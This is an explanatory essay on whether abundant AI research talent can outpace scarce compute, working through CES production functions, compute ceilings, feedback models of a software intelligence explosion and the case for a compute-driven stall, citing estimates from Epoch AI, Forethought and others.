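# How progress in AI research depends on talent and compute, and what happens when talent is abundant and compute is scarce

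## Talent, compute and the pace of AI research

Progress in artificial intelligence comes largely from research, and talent and compute are its two main inputs. Talent is the thinking that goes into finding better ways to build AI systems, whether people or AI systems do it. A measure of talent has to include the number of researchers, their skill and their speed. Compute, short for computing power, is the specialised chips on which researchers test ideas and train models. More of either input should speed up progress, but nobody knows by how much, or whether abundant talent can make up for scarce compute.

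The question has become urgent because AI systems now do part of the research themselves. Anyone with a trained model can run many copies of it, so the supply of research talent could grow within months far beyond what hiring could achieve. The supply of chips would still be limited by how fast factories can make them.

### From an idea to a trained model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to a model's internal design would let it learn more from the same amount of computing. The researcher reads, thinks, chooses a version worth trying and writes the code. The largest models cost too much to train repeatedly, so the team first compares two small models, one trained with the change and one without it. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models to see whether the gain holds. Changes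 that pass these tests go into the final training run, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

The early stages of AI research are limited by how quickly people can think, and the later stages by compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that small experiments need little compute and are usually limited by the time it takes to code them, while large experiments are limited by how long they take to run. One interviewee described a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. Some work needs very little compute, such as writing better prompts or building the software that lets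 a model use tools.

Compute matters in large part because small experiments don't always predict results at larger scales. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A team that tested the technique only on small models might have abandoned it. Researchers therefore need near-frontier experiments, which are test runs whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest training runs of their day, but a company has enough chips to run only a few of these at once.

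### Where the compute goes

An AI company uses its chips in three ways. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce released models. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute runs existing models, whether they answer customers' questions or work on the company's own research as AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). A company can move chips between these uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing for its stock market listing (examined in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

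Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final training runs for released models took 9.6% of that, and about 90% went to experiments, broadly defined to include synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference.

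These figures are uncertain because the totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the estimate, had to assume over how many years OpenAI spread its research costs. The estimate also measures spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments' share of the calculations is probably below 90%, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while a job waits or after one fails. Still, final runs also had a small share at two far smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

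Inference has since come to use a larger share of OpenAI's chips. In 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans further towards research. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. That last category includes both the inference compute used by Claude models doing research inside Anthropic and the experimental compute used by the experiments they launch. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count the division of research budgets between people, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

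### Measuring what research produces

The usual measure of research output is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. If a company needed 1,000 chips for a month to reach a certain test score last year, and needs 500 of the same chips for a month to reach it this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The gain can also be measured as more capability from the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it both ways. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data also raises algorithmic efficiency.

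Training efficiency has risen quickly, but the estimated rate depends on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) guesses that the rate is a factor of about 10 a year when all forms of training are counted, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

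Write L for talent, K for experimental compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The unknown is then a function F:

speed at which A improves = F(L, K, A)

A also appears on the right-hand side because what researchers already know affects what they find next. Earlier discoveries may help with later ones, or they may have used up the easy ideas. Economists have candidate formulas for F, including the CES function, but the data have not shown which is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Talent and compute came out as substitutes in one version but as complements in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the best models. If they are complements, a shortage of compute would limit what talent can achieve.

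### Copying researchers

Even in a boom, a company can hire only so fast. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees to 770 since that February, and Anthropic from 85 to 300 since the start of the year. These are extraordinary growth rates for a company, but software can be copied much faster. Once a model can do a researcher's job, its owner can run as many copies as the available inference chips can support, and can replace them with an improved version almost at once. But the largest data centres take about two years to build, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

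How many researchers would that make? Chan and colleagues start from the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, that a company can generate in a day. OpenAI alone has the inference compute for about 10¹³. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced on average about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives a rough price in tokens for one researcher's working day. So:

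10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is equivalent to twenty million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate of tokens per researcher-day is off by up to a factor of ten either way. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), whose own central estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from converting a day of human thought into tokens. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, but the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour implies between 800,000 and 8 million a day.

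Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems able to do expert research will cost about as much to run as today's models. They may well cost more, if expert work calls for larger models or longer reasoning. A hundredfold rise in running costs would cut twenty million researchers to 200,000. A rise of about two thousandfold would cut the number to 10,000, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimate is roughly the whole staff of the frontier companies. The conclusion that talent would become abundant therefore holds even if the assumed running cost is much too low.

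The headcount itself is less reliable. It assumes that OpenAI would stop serving all customers to free up compute for AI researchers, and it ignores that running those researchers would leave less compute for their experiments. The headcount also doesn't measure talent, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

Even a much smaller workforce would greatly increase the talent-to-compute ratio (L/K, measured relative to a starting date). If a company's research talent grew 2,000-fold in a year while its experimental compute grew fourfold, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2025, the ratio would rise 500-fold. Edelman and Emberson's *Coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers is doubling roughly every month* (2026) suggests the ratio may already be rising, although spending on agents is only a loose measure of research thinking.

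### Why the past is a poor guide

No AI company has ever worked at such a ratio. Talent and compute rose together in the years the data cover. OpenAI, for example, doubled its staff in 2023 and multiplied its compute by about 17 over the next two years. This makes it very hard to tell which input drove progress. Three invented formulas, each starting from L = K = 1, show the difficulty.

| Formula for the speed of progress | Talent and compute both double | Talent rises 1,000-fold, compute stays fixed |
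|---|---|---|
| L^0.9 × K^0.1 | 2 times faster | about 500 times faster |
| L^0.1 × K^0.9 | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| the smaller of L and K | 2 times faster | no change |

If talent and compute had grown exactly in step, no one could tell these formulas apart, even with perfect records. Their actual growth was less even, so the records contain some information, but little about the right-hand column.

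Some of the progress people credit to ideas also depended on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a series of past innovations and found that most gave small compute savings that were about the same at every model size, while a few gave savings that grew with scale. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The same idea would have been worth much less if training runs had stayed small. Estimates that attribute the whole gain to research effort will therefore overstate the progress to expect when compute stops growing. It is hard to say by how much, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations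 and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10²³.

Forethought asked five AI researchers how fast progress would be if 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues and each copy thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the labour. The scenario assumed that compute would keep growing at its usual rate and that there would be enough extra chips to run the copies. The researchers' guesses, based only on intuition, ranged from 2 to 20 times today's pace.

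### Stall and sharp takeoff

In a stall, progress slows to the pace that growth in compute allows, however abundant the talent. That pace may still be fairly fast. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. While trends like these last, researchers can run more and larger experiments every year.

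*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI progress depends on compute growth. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. In the model, the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The model rules out a takeoff by assumption, so it illustrates how progress could stall but is not evidence that it will.

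In a sharp takeoff, also called a software intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating with compute roughly fixed. "Intelligence explosion" alone has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder case self-sustaining acceleration. Their test for the milder case is whether the growth rate of A goes up as A rises, with human labour, training compute and every other outside input held fixed. If the growth rate goes down instead, the process fizzles out.

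Suppose algorithmic efficiency first doubles in five months. In a takeoff, the next doubling takes perhaps four months and the one after that about three, even with no new chips. If the second doubling instead takes seven months and the third ten, AI researchers may still have brought a burst of very fast progress, but it fades, and the pace then depends on how quickly new chips arrive.

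## Formulas that link talent and compute to progress

Economists have long studied a similar problem in factories, where output depends on workers and machines. They usually use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and most people who model AI research have borrowed it.

### The CES function

A CES function is a kind of average of two inputs. One adjustable number, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace the other, anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, the function is an ordinary average, and a company with hardly any compute could make up for it with enough researchers. At the other, the function equals the smaller of the two inputs, and the same company would gain nothing from extra researchers unless it also got more chips.

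Write Y for the pace of progress, K for experimental compute and L for talent, and choose units so that all three equal 1 today. Then:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula for Y raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ to undo the first step. The weight on compute, γ (gamma), is between 0 and 1. At today's mix of inputs, a 1% rise in compute speeds up progress by about γ%, and a 1% rise in talent by about (1−γ)%. Doubling both inputs always doubles Y.

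When ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and talent and compute are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Progress then needs some of each input, but enough talent can still produce any rate of progress on a fixed stock of chips. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of K and L. Economists call this fixed proportions, because research then needs a set number of chips for each researcher, and a surplus of either adds nothing.

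Many papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), in place of ρ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). The elasticity measures how much a company shifts its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If salaries rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to talent by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 20% when σ is 2. Talent and compute are complements when σ is below 1 (ρ below 0) and substitutes when σ is above 1.

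### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Suppose compute stays at today's level, so K = 1, and ρ is below 0. A negative power turns large numbers into small ones. With ρ = −0.2, for example, L^ρ is 0.25 when talent is a thousand times today's level and 0.06 when it is a million times today's level. As talent grows without limit, the talent term vanishes and leaves:

ceiling = γ^(1/ρ)

Progress cannot exceed this speed, however much talent is added. With γ = ½, the ceiling is 2 times today's pace for ρ = −1, 5.7 times for ρ = −0.4, 32 times for ρ = −0.2 and about 1,000 times for ρ = −0.1. There is no ceiling when ρ is 0 or higher.

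The value of ρ also determines how much talent can grow before the shortage of compute noticeably slows progress. With ρ = −0.4, progress reaches half its maximum speed once talent has grown about 17-fold, while with ρ = −0.2 that takes a 14,000-fold increase.

The weight γ gets less attention than ρ, but a modest change in it can lower the ceilings substantially. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses ½ throughout. One way to check this value is to look at spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted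 for the other two thirds, γ would be ⅔, and the ceilings of 2, 5.7 and 32 would fall to 1.5, 2.8 and 7.6. The estimate covers the cost of developing particular models, so it is only a loose guide to research as a whole.

### Similar at familiar ratios, far apart at extreme ones

The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, when talent grows and compute does not. It uses γ = ½.

| Talent compared with today | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
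|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | none | none |

The speeds of progress for ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0 differ by about 2% when talent doubles, and by a factor of almost 180 when it grows a millionfold. To tell the two functions apart after a doubling of talent, researchers would have to measure the speed of progress to within a couple of per cent. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising are far less precise.

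Estimates of ρ from other industries don't solve the problem. Forethought points out that they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and that economists use the CES function largely because its mathematics is convenient. The function assumes a constant elasticity, but the true elasticity could be 0.7 at today's ratio of talent to compute and quite different at a thousand times that ratio. Even a perfect measurement today would then give the wrong ceiling.

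### Adding the feedback loop

The table describes a single moment. It leaves out the effect of today's discoveries on tomorrow's research, which decides whether a burst of progress lasts. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the CES function inside a model of how algorithmic efficiency, A, changes over time:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. F is the CES function, which now measures research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

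The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ = 1, a constant research effort raises A by the same percentage every year. Each doubling of A takes more effort than the last if φ is below 1, because ideas get harder to find, and less effort if φ is above 1.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much efficiency is lost when researchers work in parallel. With λ = 1, twice the research effort gives twice the speed. A lower value means that researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, and with λ = ½, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the speed. The same λ turns a ceiling of 32 on research effort into a lower ceiling of 5.7 on the speed of progress.

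Talent enters the loop once an AI system can do a researcher's job:

L = H + A × (inference compute) / c

Here H is human talent and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A = 1. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. H soon becomes a negligible part of L, and L grows in proportion to A.

This step makes the strong assumption that a discovery which halves the cost of training a model also halves the cost of running one. It also counts only the number of AI researchers, not any improvement in their quality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion" for this reason and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

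With compute fixed and L proportional to A, the whole loop eventually behaves like a much simpler equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The number p combines all the effects of a higher A on the speed of research. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. In the earlier examples, p is 0.5 for the burst that fades and about 1.3 for the takeoff. In the takeoff, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into roughly 27 months, which economists call explosive growth. Nobody expects A to become infinite, and the equation would stop describing reality well before then.

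### The conditions for explosive growth

Growth is explosive only if p is above 1, and p depends on how easily talent can replace compute. The last column of the table shows what happens if the first doubling takes five months, using the invented values φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = ½.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort eventually grows in proportion to | Condition for explosive growth | Successive doublings of A, in months |
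|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | nothing (it approaches a ceiling) | φ > 1 | 5, 7.6, 11.5 |
| σ = 1 | A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 5, 5.7, 6.6 |
| σ above 1 | A | φ + λ > 1 | 5, 4.4, 3.8 |

If talent and compute are complements, research effort can't rise above a fixed multiple of the available compute. Extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing, and F stops contributing to growth. Progress can then keep accelerating only if discoveries make later discoveries easier, by enough that φ is above 1. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the long record of research getting harder in other fields supports their view.

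In the Cobb-Douglas case, extra talent always helps, but fixed compute reduces its effect. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research effort by 2^(1−γ), or about 1.4 when γ = ½. The gain shrinks further because the researchers work in parallel. The remaining gain must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If talent and compute are substitutes, research can eventually run almost entirely on talent, so doubling A doubles research effort. Growth is explosive if this larger workforce more than makes up for duplicated work and ideas becoming harder to find.

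That last condition is often written in terms of the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In this model r = λ/(1−φ) if φ < 1. When talent and compute are substitutes, φ + λ > 1 is therefore the same as r > 1, the threshold Chan and colleagues use. In the Cobb-Douglas case r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), or 2 when γ = ½. An estimate of r between 1 and 2 could therefore imply either an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on whether fixed compute holds research back.

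The sharp cutoff at σ = 1 is a little misleading, because the conditions describe what happens after A has grown without limit. With γ = ½ and σ = 0.99, research effort has a ceiling of about 10³⁰ times today's level, and a takeoff would run into other obstacles long before getting near it. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is about 500 times today's level, which would still allow a great deal of acceleration, while at σ = 0.5 it is only twice today's level.

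The same goes for the line at p = 1. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. If the speed of progress is proportional to A × log A, for instance, A grows as an exponential of an exponential. More importantly, the equation assumes that every small improvement feeds back into research at once, whereas a new model takes time to design and train. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as a month, A can jump only finitely many times in any period, so it never becomes infinite, however large the jumps are. Progress could still be extremely fast, so a minimum generation time changes the shape of a takeoff more than it rules one out.

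### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The conditions above treat experimental compute as fixed, but better algorithms may effectively increase it. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought argues that the number of experiments is what limits research, and that a takeoff would therefore increase both essential inputs to research.

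The model can include this effect by replacing K with A^m × K, where m measures how strongly better algorithms increase effective experimental compute. If σ is below 1, so that the scarcer input limits progress, and m is between 0 and 1, the condition for explosive growth is φ + mλ > 1. This ranges from the demanding condition φ > 1 at m = 0 to φ + λ > 1 at m = 1. The latter is the same as the condition for substitutes, because the number of experiments then grows as fast as the number of researchers.

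Much therefore depends on which experiments research needs. In an alternative version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (experimental compute) / (training compute of the largest models)

Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they make the largest models more capable as well as the test runs. A test at a given fraction of the frontier still uses as many chips as before, so m is 0 in this version. The factor x allows for extrapolation from small runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect whether growth is explosive, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, x would rise along with A, which would have the same effect as a positive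 m.

Some models drop the CES function and simply multiply powers of the inputs. With the number of chips fixed, one version is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^m × K)^a × (A^d × L)^λ

Here L is the number of AI researchers that the chips could run at the start, and d measures how much the talent those chips supply grows as algorithms improve. The exponent a measures the effect of experimental compute. Growth is explosive if φ + ma + dλ is above 1, where φ is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, ma is the gain from experiments that need less compute, and dλ is the gain from more or better researchers. The value of d is probably the hardest to estimate, since discoveries in agriculture or chemistry don't directly make the researchers in those fields more productive. All the exponents could also fall as algorithms approach the limits of what the chips can do.

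This version makes the feedback easy to follow, but it can't show whether compute is a bottleneck. It multiplies powers of its inputs, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function, and such functions have no ceiling. A forecaster who uses this equation therefore assumes from the start that enough talent can overcome any shortage of experiments.

### Redesigning research around abundant talent

Estimates of σ usually cover a short period, when companies keep working in much the same way. Given more time, they can change their methods. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) argued that this explains why most estimates for labour and capital put σ below 1, even though the long-run behaviour of growing economies fits the Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1.

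Jones thinks of each production method as suited to a particular mix of inputs. A factory designed for ten workers gains little from a hundred, so the short-run elasticity is low. Over time, someone may invent a method suited to a hundred workers. The long-run relationship between inputs and output assumes the best available method for each mix, so the long-run elasticity depends on how easily people can find new methods.

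In terms of the earlier table, suppose each research method has ρ = −0.4. If the company has a thousand times the talent but the same compute, and keeps its present method, progress becomes 4.9 times as fast. If it finds a method suited to the new ratio of talent to compute, and the best methods at each ratio trace out a Cobb-Douglas curve, progress becomes 32 times as fast.

Whether the best methods trace out such a curve depends on which ideas are there to find. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2004) gives each new method two random numbers, one for how productive it makes labour and one for capital. Jones proves that the long-run function is Cobb-Douglas if the two numbers are independent and both follow a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but never run out. In the 2003 paper, a simulation with 300 random methods gave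 a slope of 0.336; the predicted slope was ⅓.

Growiec (2006) dropped the assumption that the two numbers are independent and obtained a wider family of long-run functions, which includes the CES function as well as Cobb-Douglas. The ceiling can therefore remain even after companies have redesigned everything they do.

Forethought applies Jones's argument to AI research. An influx of millions of AI researchers might at first achieve little, because existing methods rely on large experiments, but fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise the work in days or weeks. This assumes that they can find new methods mainly by thinking. If they have to test those methods in near-frontier experiments, the shortage of compute will slow the reorganisation too. Jones was also explaining how economies adapted as capital per worker grew over decades, whereas AI companies would have to adapt in months to far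 less compute per researcher.

A related argument is that AI progress comes from several kinds of work, and a company can concentrate on those that need little compute. Suppose 99% of today's progress comes from work with ρ = −0.4 and 1% from work with ρ = 0, such as better software around an existing model, and that the two contributions add up. With a million times the talent and no more compute, the work that contributes 1% today would alone produce progress at 10 times today's total pace, and the rest would add 5.5 times today's pace.

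However, contributions are not always additive. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, each using half the compute. If AI can improve only one part, even a perfect solution to it would at most double algorithmic efficiency. How much the easy routes can achieve depends on whether they can replace the hard ones or only complement them.

### A ceiling that rises as AI improves

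So far the weights in the CES function have stayed constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets them change as AI takes over more of the tasks that make up research. The model divides research into many tasks that complement one another. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, and only people can do the rest. If human talent stays fixed and AI labour grows without limit, research effort approaches:

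ceiling = (human talent) × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses as a baseline, each halving of the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the ceiling about sixfold. Research can therefore keep accelerating if the ceiling rises fast enough, even if σ is below 1 and research is never fully automated.

Tadepalli finds that an explosion then requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling, and the cost of running AI researchers to fall quickly enough for their output to keep up with that ceiling. Meeting one requirement doesn't make up for missing the other. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

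Tadepalli's conclusion differs from Whitfill and Wu's because the scarce input is different. The ceiling in Tadepalli's model comes from tasks that only people can do, and the model leaves out experimental compute. A company short of compute for experiments could avoid a ceiling in a similar way if better AI steadily reduced the share of research that depends on experiments. But an AI system that can design an experiment perfectly may still have to run it, so progress in automation doesn't by itself show that this share is falling.

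### What the local elasticity can reveal

Researchers may be able to tell whether progress is accelerating without knowing the formula. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the function's shape isn't obvious because it depends on two things researchers understand poorly: how much extra intelligence helps research and how AI systems differ from people. To know whether acceleration is sustaining itself now, researchers need only the local elasticity, the response to a small change from the present position.

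In terms of elasticities, their test is whether a 1% rise in A increases the speed at which A improves by more than 1%. They add up the effects of the different paths by which A influences that speed. Past discoveries affect research directly, usually by making new ideas harder to find. A higher A also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. The strength of this second path is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in A raised capability by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability sped up research by 0.3%, the path would contribute 0.6. With a direct effect of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and progress would be accelerating.

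The test's weakness is that elasticities change. In the CES model, the total elasticity is φ plus λ times the elasticity of research effort with respect to talent. That last elasticity equals 1−γ at today's mix of inputs, whatever the value of ρ, so when γ = ½ it is ½ in every column of the table of speeds. If φ = 0.6, λ = 1 and AI already does all the research, the total is 1.1 in every column, and even a perfect measurement today would show the same acceleration in each. With ρ = 0 the acceleration continues indefinitely, but with ρ = −0.2 it ends once talent has grown 7.6-fold, and with ρ = −0.4 it ends once talent has grown 2.8-fold.

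Repeating the measurements as talent grows would be more informative. With compute fixed and talent ten times today's level, the elasticity with respect to talent would be 0.28 for ρ = −0.4, 0.39 for ρ = −0.2 and 0.5 for ρ = 0. At a thousand times today's level, the three values would be 0.06, 0.20 and 0.5. These gaps are much easier to detect than a 2% difference in speed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much talent and compute teams get or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the benefit of extra researchers fell steadily as AI agents multiplied, it would be an early sign that compute was becoming the bottleneck.

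## The view that progress stalls for lack of compute

People who expect a stall argue that machine learning advances through experiments. No theory reliably predicts which changes to a model will help, so researchers have to try them. Forethought, which doubts the conclusion but sets out the case for it, has an imaginary sceptic say, "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works."

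### Why more researchers may only lengthen the queue

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, but its researchers devise only 50. Doubling the staff would double the number of experiments run. If the staff doubled again, they would propose 200 experiments a week, but the company could run only 100. The extra researchers could still help by choosing better experiments and designing them to waste less compute. The sceptic accepts this but expects the gains to run out, because at some point more thought will no longer improve the experiments.

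That alone would not cause a stall, since progress could stay at its new, faster pace. The sceptic therefore adds that ideas get harder to find, so later discoveries take more experiments. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1,000 experiments and each further doubling takes twice as many as the last. For a company that runs 100 experiments a week, the first three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 weeks. If AI researchers make every experiment five times as informative, the doublings take 2, 4, 8 and then 16 weeks. The first three are faster than the original 10 weeks, but the fourth is slower.

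Only more chips can stop this slowdown, and progress slows to the rate at which new chips become available. AI could also help make chips, but Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that for this, companies would have to use AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain.

The example assumes that every experiment needs the same amount of compute. If that amount halved each time algorithmic efficiency doubled, the company could run twice as many experiments by the time it needed them, and every doubling would take equally long. The argument for a stall is therefore strongest if research depends on near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms don't reduce the compute those need.

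### The comparison with manufacturing

Epoch AI's researchers had earlier found, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, that the returns to software research might be high enough for a takeoff. They warned, however, that their model treated thinking as the only input. If progress also needs experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they require, the model overstates the case for a takeoff.

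The 2025 post, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, centres on that warning. If thinking and experiments are complements, they wrote, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". How long the acceleration lasts depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, and they knew of no good estimate for AI research. For illustration, they used a 2014 paper by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, they concluded, a takeoff would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

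The post doesn't show how it reaches the tenfold figure, and Forethought, which could not tell where it came from, reconstructed the argument as a ceiling on the speed of progress. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.43, and with equal weights on talent and compute the ceiling is about 5 times today's pace. (Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6.) This ceiling doesn't limit total improvement, so a company progressing at five times today's pace could pass a tenfold gain and keep going.

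The feedback model from the previous section gives a better match. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that talent grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and that researchers never duplicate one another's work. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the acceleration ends before efficiency has risen tenfold unless φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones, is above about 0.73, which would mean returns to research effort of about 3.7. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimate from a chess program, which is only 0.83, too low for progress to accelerate at all. So the tenfold figure is reasonable if the borrowed elasticity is right, although progress could continue at a slowing pace after the acceleration ends.

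Erdil and Barnett also offer some evidence from AI itself. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it can't show how far talent could replace them. Talent was also growing quickly in those years, so this is weak evidence even that experiments matter.

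Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is that better programming libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, language models had already automated much of the work of research without any explosion of progress. This suggests that research tasks complement one another. They acknowledge that this evidence has less bearing on compute, because a scientist who no longer writes routine code may be held up by some other task that takes thought. They call all their evidence low-quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, but conclude that a takeoff driven by software alone should be considered unlikely by default.

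### How well the factory estimate carries over

Elasticities are hard to estimate even for factories. Economists want to isolate the effect of changing the amount of labour, but a firm that expects strong sales hires workers and buys machines at the same time, and the new machines often include new technology. According to Forethought, published values of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, compute would then limit progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. At the lower limit, AI researchers would make little difference, while at the upper limit a company could make a century's progress in a year. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.7.

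Most of the estimates also cover too short a time for firms to adopt new methods, and a far narrower range of ratios than abundant AI researchers would create. Factory data also count workers but largely miss differences in how well they think. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was 6 times, which is above the ceiling of 5 implied by the factory elasticity. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because a company staffed entirely by median researchers would be slower than a real one. Either the eight researchers overestimated the effect of talent, or compute limits AI research less than the factory estimate implies.

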